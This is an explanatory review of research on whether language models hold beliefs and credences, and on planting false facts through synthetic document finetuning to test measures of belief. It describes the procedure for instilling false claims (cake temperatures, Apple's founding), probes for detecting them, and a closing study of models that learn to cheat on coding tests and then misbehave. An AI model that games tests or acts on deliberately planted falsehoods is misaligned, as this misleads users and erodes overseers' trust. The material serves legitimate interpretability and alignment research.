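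The accuracy criterion also makes false beliefs awkward to study. If a method identifies "Sydney" as a model's belief about the capital of Australia, the model may hold that false belief or the method may have failed. To tell which, researchers need a model with a known false belief, which they can create by planting one.

### Three ways to measure a credence

A model could also be more or less sure that Canberra is the capital. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three common ways to measure one. With invented results, the same model might give these figures:

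| Method | Question | Result | Implied credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability | How confident are you that Canberra is Australia's capital? | "90%" | 90% |
| Agreement across samples | What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra" in 62 of 100 tries | 62% |
| Token probabilities | Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | "Yes" has a probability of 0.50 | 50% |

Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences. Credences might explain, for instance, how a model can move around a simulated space using text commands and then describe its layout. But learned patterns in language might explain that too, so Keeling and Street call the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that models could have credences that none of the three methods track.

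When a model reports its confidence, the software samples the number like any other text, so the next try might give a different number. Asking many times would show how much it varies. Agreement across sampled answers is also a flawed measure of confidence, because it depends on settings that the user chooses. Lowering the temperature makes a model answer "Canberra" more often when asked for Australia's capital, although its weights, and presumably any credence it has, stay the same.

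Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 with no tokens excluded is the least arbitrary setting, but they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. There is also some reason to expect a mismatch, because a person who is 62% sure that Canberra is Australia's capital will answer "Canberra" every time. If a model did the same, the frequency of its answer would be 100% even though its credence was 62%.

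Token probabilities belong to words, while credences belong to propositions. Suppose that "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "Sure" and "Absolutely" together have 0.10, "No" and its synonyms have 0.20, "Probably" has 0.12 and irrelevant tokens have the rest. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 50%, and adding the synonyms gives 60%. Leaving out everything except clear answers gives

$$\frac{P(\text{yes words})}{P(\text{yes words}) + P(\text{no words})} = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.20} = 75\%$$

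But "Probably" is also a sensible answer, and there is no obvious way to combine its probability of 0.12 with the confidence the word expresses. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Canberra is the capital?" would change all the figures again.

These arguments are reasons not to treat any single reading as the model's credence. The readings may still be noisy measurements of the same thing, which researchers can investigate by checking whether they predict each other.

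### Predicting 16 answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 16 different prompts about each case. They assumed that a model's answers about a case all depend on one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which stands for its degree of belief. If it acts as though it has a belief, $z$ should predict its stated probability and also its decisions. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, the formula is

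$$\log\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that the model answers yes. The number $\alpha_j$ sets how high $z$ must be before "yes" becomes the likelier answer, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply the answer changes around that point. For example, if the switch comes at $z = 0.2$ and a case has $z = 0.3$, the model will answer yes 75% of the time with $\beta_j = 2$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta_j = 10$.

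The formula is deliberately simple because, with complicated enough rules, a single number could encode any set of answers, and a good fit would mean nothing. In this formula, a higher $z$ must make "yes" more likely in every decision. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

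- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age and blood pressure history;
- whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given the transcript so far;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

In three of the 16 prompts, the model had to estimate how likely the event was, once as a number and twice by choosing from five categories. In the other 13, it had to make a decision. One of these was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, the second offered a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise, and the third told the model to decide whether to screen given that missing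 a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. A model that maximises its expected score should switch from no to yes at 20% in all three.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases, separately for each of nine models and each domain. On new cases, they estimated $z$ from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5.

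The most capable models had concordances of about 0.8 to 0.95. Weaker models scored much lower, and their decisions depended only loosely on $z$. However, the researchers kept only cases with 16 usable responses, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but nearly all cases for most other models.

For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate when the formula was fitted without any bets, or without any cases from the domain being tested, so the fit is less likely to have come from quirks of particular prompts. Weaker models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded as a threshold. This could be incoherence or caution about betting.

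In the best models, the single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of $z$ estimated from all the other answers. Asking for a probability therefore seems to be a good way to measure whatever makes these models' decisions predictable. This bears directly on Keeling and Street's doubts, but they mean by a credence a mental state that causes behaviour, whereas researchers fitted $z$ to the behaviour afterwards.

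### Whether coherent behaviour is enough

The test draws on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Smolin and Wilder don't claim that this view is correct, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

An ordinary kidney-risk calculator could do extremely well on the test by computing a probability from the patient's details and comparing it with each threshold, but few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" when it behaves as if it had a belief, whether or not it really has one. In passages that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers says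 that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them, and that most philosophers don't think the right behaviour is sufficient for belief.

Representationalists also want to find an internal state that has the right content and plays the right role in producing the answers. Smolin and Wilder didn't look for one. All 16 prompts included an instruction to reason before answering, so a capable model could have written out a probability each time and then applied the stated rule. Its decisions would then be coherent even if nothing like $z$ existed before it began to write.

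Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain reverses a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about the current context than a psychological state. The 16 prompts varied the decision and the payoffs, but none asked the model to play a villain or mislead anyone, so the high scores don't show that the hidden number would persist under such an instruction.

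A more important limitation for factual knowledge is that the cases called for uncertain judgments from evidence in the prompt, whereas a model has to get the name of Australia's capital from its weights. Measuring concordance also requires cases on which the model's answers differ. A model that was certain of every capital would give the same answers each time, leaving nothing to rank.

Obscure facts would make a better test. A researcher could ask a model whether each of 500 small towns dates from before 1850, then ask for a probability, offer bets and have the model decide whether to print the claim on a plaque without checking. One hidden number might not be enough to predict the model's responses for every kind of fact. For example, researchers could change OLMo2-1B's stated and implied years separately, so predicting both would probably take two numbers.

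### Whose belief it would be

Even if a chatbot's answers meet all these tests, it isn't obvious what holds the belief. It could be the model with its weights, the model in one conversation, or a persona, meaning a stable character that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the arguments. Chalmers rejects the first option, partly because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different conversations. A particular computer is no better a candidate, because one machine may handle many conversations at once, and a single conversation may pass between several machines.

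Chalmers instead favours the conversation thread, which he thinks continues even if the company switches models halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model has to reread the transcript and compute its own internal states, so any belief-like states in the old model disappear. They think the best candidates are the model in one conversation, the model in one conversation while it keeps the same persona, and the model with that persona across conversations.

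Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much a belief varies within one model. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. For each case, they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. For instance, a model might answer near 30% after one piece and near 60% after another, although both began from the same evidence.

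In a further test, the researchers followed each piece of reasoning with all 16 prompts. Answers generally predicted each other better when they came after the same reasoning, sometimes much better, but answers that came after different reasoning usually predicted each other to some extent too. The weights therefore seem to account for what the answers have in common, while each conversation also affects them. Neither model tested was among the strongest. Reasoning would also probably shift answers less on a familiar fact than on whether a stranger is a werewolf.

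In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes inside Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. Its training included prompts that told the model to give the opposite of the real answer, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which answer the model was about to give. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. By the end, the probe's readings had reversed on questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but stayed roughly the same on unrelated questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

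The conversation had this effect even though a different model had written the replies. A science fiction story, clearly presented as one in the prompt, had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be taking on a role suggested by the conversation, which would be a reason to attribute the changed belief to the conversation or the persona. The readings on basic science stayed steady, which suggests that some other beliefs belong to the model more generally.

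Whether a belief can be attributed to a model as a whole may depend on the claim. If a model treats Canberra as Australia's capital in every conversation and role, it is reasonable to call this the model's belief. But GPT-4's answer about Crimea depended on the prompt, so "GPT-4 believes that Crimea belongs to Ukraine" is at most true of GPT-4 in certain languages and roles.

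## Planting false facts to test measures of belief

Researchers can test a measure of a model's beliefs by training the model on a false claim, because they then know what they taught it. If the model comes to believe the claim, a good measure should detect the belief. They can't check a measure against what GPT-4 believes about Crimea, for example, because nobody knows for certain what it believes.

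Researchers choose the text a model is trained on, but this controls its beliefs only indirectly. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, checking whether a planted belief took hold requires essentially the same tests as checking for any other belief. If the model learned only to recite the claim and the test checked only for recitation, both the planting and the test would seem to have worked.

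Testing a model known to be pretending is a firmer check on measures of belief. The blog post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes a test in which a model was told to pretend that a false claim about honey spoiling was true. It scored 100% on all four measures of belief from an earlier study. A copy trained on 10,000 documents containing the claim scored lower, between roughly 50% and 80%.

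### How synthetic document finetuning works

Synthetic document finetuning is further training on invented documents that all treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant claims such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write an account, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting reasons and consequences.
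2. Have a text model list types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, think of specific documents of each type, write them, and then criticise and revise them.
3. Put a marker at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, so that the model doesn't bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.
4. Train a chat model to predict the text, as in pre-training.
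5. Question the model in ordinary chats.

Planting each claim took 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 to generate. The detailed account matters because changing one fact affects others. For example, if gravity followed a different law, the length of a year might change.

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims of four kinds, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

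| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

### Use, challenge and internal resemblance

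Slocum and colleagues compared this training with system prompts and with AlphaEdit. For each claim, they used the most convincing of 20 system prompts that Claude wrote. AlphaEdit directly changes the weights that link a subject to an object, such as France to its capital.

The first tests checked whether a model used the false claim without being asked about it. A model might have to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the trained models and the prompted ones usually used the claim, except in practical tasks where it was egregiously false. The AlphaEdit models mostly didn't use it. But AlphaEdit works on short statements, so the researchers had to break each account into single sentences. Its failure here is little evidence of how well it can replace one capital with another.

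These scores leave out ambiguous responses. If 40 responses fit the false claim, 10 fit the truth and 50 are ambiguous, the score is 80%.

The researchers then challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false, asking them to find errors in a text that made the claim, and having Claude argue against it for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the trained ones mostly kept it unless it was egregious. Longer thinking didn't consistently help models reject the claim either. Qwen3-32B changed sides during its thinking at most 10% of the time.

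For the internal tests, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements. After synthetic document finetuning, the probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false. It did the same for prompted models, which is a reason to doubt it, because those models easily abandoned the claims. A prompt may temporarily change a model's beliefs, or the probe may detect what the current text treats as true.

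The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a stricter probe to separate the planted false claims from both planted and unplanted true facts. They always tested the probe on a fact left out of its training. It detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Detecting a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, and the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than web pages do.

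### Which claims take hold

Egregious errors were the hardest to plant. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Claims were easier to plant if the model already gave them a higher probability, which accounted for about 60% of the variation in most of the results. For events after its training cutoff, the model often favoured the false version even before planting. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) similarly found that models learned codes for medical terms faster if they already had partial information about them.

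The documents didn't need to look real. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the account and stating the claim more directly helped a lot, but removing obvious signs of forgery, such as "[Name Here]", mattered much less. Even a notice at the top saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false weakened belief only in the egregious claims. But when the researchers trained a model on chats with an instruction to pretend the claim was true, the model stopped making the claim once they removed the instruction.

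The variety of the training documents also mattered, but only for some tests. Models trained on paraphrases of a single account answered direct questions about the claim roughly as well as models trained on varied documents, so direct questions alone would not have shown that they were much worse at using the claim in other reasoning.

### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special field of its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim in that field, and then tested the model on new claims.

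An ordinary model may also follow a false statement in its prompt, but it often mentions where the statement came from. Sutradhar and Roger therefore defined the belief rate as the share of responses that act on the claim without citing the field or the prompt, either in the answer or in the model's thinking. On simple questions, the rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

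This measure may be too strict, because naming a source doesn't imply disbelief. Someone who read about a merger in a newspaper can name the newspaper and still believe the story. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the claims after training, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt.

The measure can also be too lenient. In one response counted as belief, the model's thinking dated Python's invention to 2015 "as per the given account", though the question had also mentioned an account. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on claims without citing them. This raised the belief rate, but they acknowledge the model may just have learned not to mention its source.

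For comparison, the researchers trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single claim. The model with claims in its prompt used most kinds of claim nearly as often as these models did when reasoning about a claim's consequences or making rough estimates. It cited the prompt far more in practical tasks and abandoned claims more easily when users objected, but it kept the claim through two objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original Qwen3-8B.

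Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the models. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates internal states into words the model is inclined to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words at the end of the special field meant something like "false" or "wrong".

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
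| Trained on documents about one claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one claim | A claim planted in another model | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe claims in the field | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe claims in the field | True | 0.010 |

The lens, unlike the ordinary truth probe, distinguishes the models trained to accept the claim from the original model, which only has the claim in its prompt. But training also reduced the signal for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so it may have made the model less likely to register false statements in general. The lens also couldn't predict, before the reinforcement learning, which claims the model would maintain when users objected.

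### A false founding date

One of the false claims Sutradhar and Roger used was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. (Apple dates from 1976, and Gates co-founded Microsoft.) The answers below are invented.

| Question | Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What year did Apple start? | 1995 | Repetition, which also fits belief or pretence |
| How old was Apple when the iPhone came out in 2007? | 12 | Use of the date in a simple inference |
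| Could Apple have released a computer in 1984? | No, it didn't exist yet | Use of the date against a well-known fact |
| What year did Apple start? | 1995, according to the facts provided | Reading from the prompt, with or without belief |
| Stop any role-play. What year should I put in a legal filing? | 1976, after earlier answers of 1995 | Playing along |

A model that was only pretending to believe the planted date could also subtract 1995 from 2007, so the second answer doesn't rule out pretence. Questions about facts that the new date should have changed are more revealing. When a user mentioned Apple's 1976 origins in California, OLMo-2-7B still answered that the company was founded in Seattle in 1995, and attributed the confusion to a 2006 rebranding that never happened. Yet the same reply dated the Apple logo to 1977. The planted date had changed the model's account of Apple's founding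 but not of the rest of its history. Similarly, a year in a system prompt often changed the year a model stated but not its verb tenses.

The last question in the table can reveal that a model is pretending, but a model that keeps the claim may still be pretending. Slocum and colleagues found that a model told to pretend often dropped the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning. In the honey test, however, the pretending model kept scoring nearly 100% under two similar instructions. The blogger then tried to make pretending dangerous, by planting the claim that bleach is a good sports drink and having users say they were about to drink some. The results didn't separate the trained model from the others as expected, and a commenter suspected that the trained model hadn't learned the claim well.

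### Planted facts and ordinary facts

A measure that classifies pretence as belief in these experiments can't be trusted with ordinary facts. Even one that works on planted facts may fail on ordinary ones, because a model learns the two in different ways.

The most obvious difference is timing. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about people with made-up names, one set after another. A probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all the facts mixed together, its accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe meant to detect belief could therefore be detecting how recently the model learned something. Slocum and colleagues reduced this risk by planting true facts as well as false ones. Without the true ones, false events from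 before the cutoff were easier to detect with their stricter probe.

Planted facts are also far more concentrated in a model's training than ordinary ones. Models usually accepted a planted claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Liu and colleagues' best cut-off for predicting whether OLMo-7B knew a fact in English was 108 documents, about 20 to 90 times fewer. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and a planted claim often has to override a fact the model has already learned. Late training can also disturb what a model already knows. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model trained on facts about new people at first lost much of its knowledge of the old ones while learning very little about the new. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, models trained on documents about a single claim gave invented things, such as the "Ondari River", a 34% probability of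 being real on average, up from 1% in the original model. So a model may accept a planted claim partly because the training has made it worse at recognising fiction.

Planted facts can come up too often or too rarely. Some of Slocum and colleagues' models revealed their planted facts when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, found the opposite problem in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which could state the planted information when asked but often didn't use it in tasks. Leaving out the markers and the ordinary web pages helped, so how widely a model uses a planted fact depends partly on the training method.

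*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether a planted belief affects what a model learns later. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can start to misbehave in other ways, but a prompt that calls the cheating acceptable during training prevents this. Jose and Stastny used about 56,000 documents to plant the idea that the cheating was acceptable, and the model endorsed it and defended it in debates. After learning to cheat, however, the model misbehaved more than models without the planted idea, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Planting steered later learning as intended when it created a new association instead of overriding an old one. The idea about cheating was a value judgement, but if facts behave the same way, a founding date for an invented town would be a better stand-in for ordinary knowledge than a new founding date for Apple.
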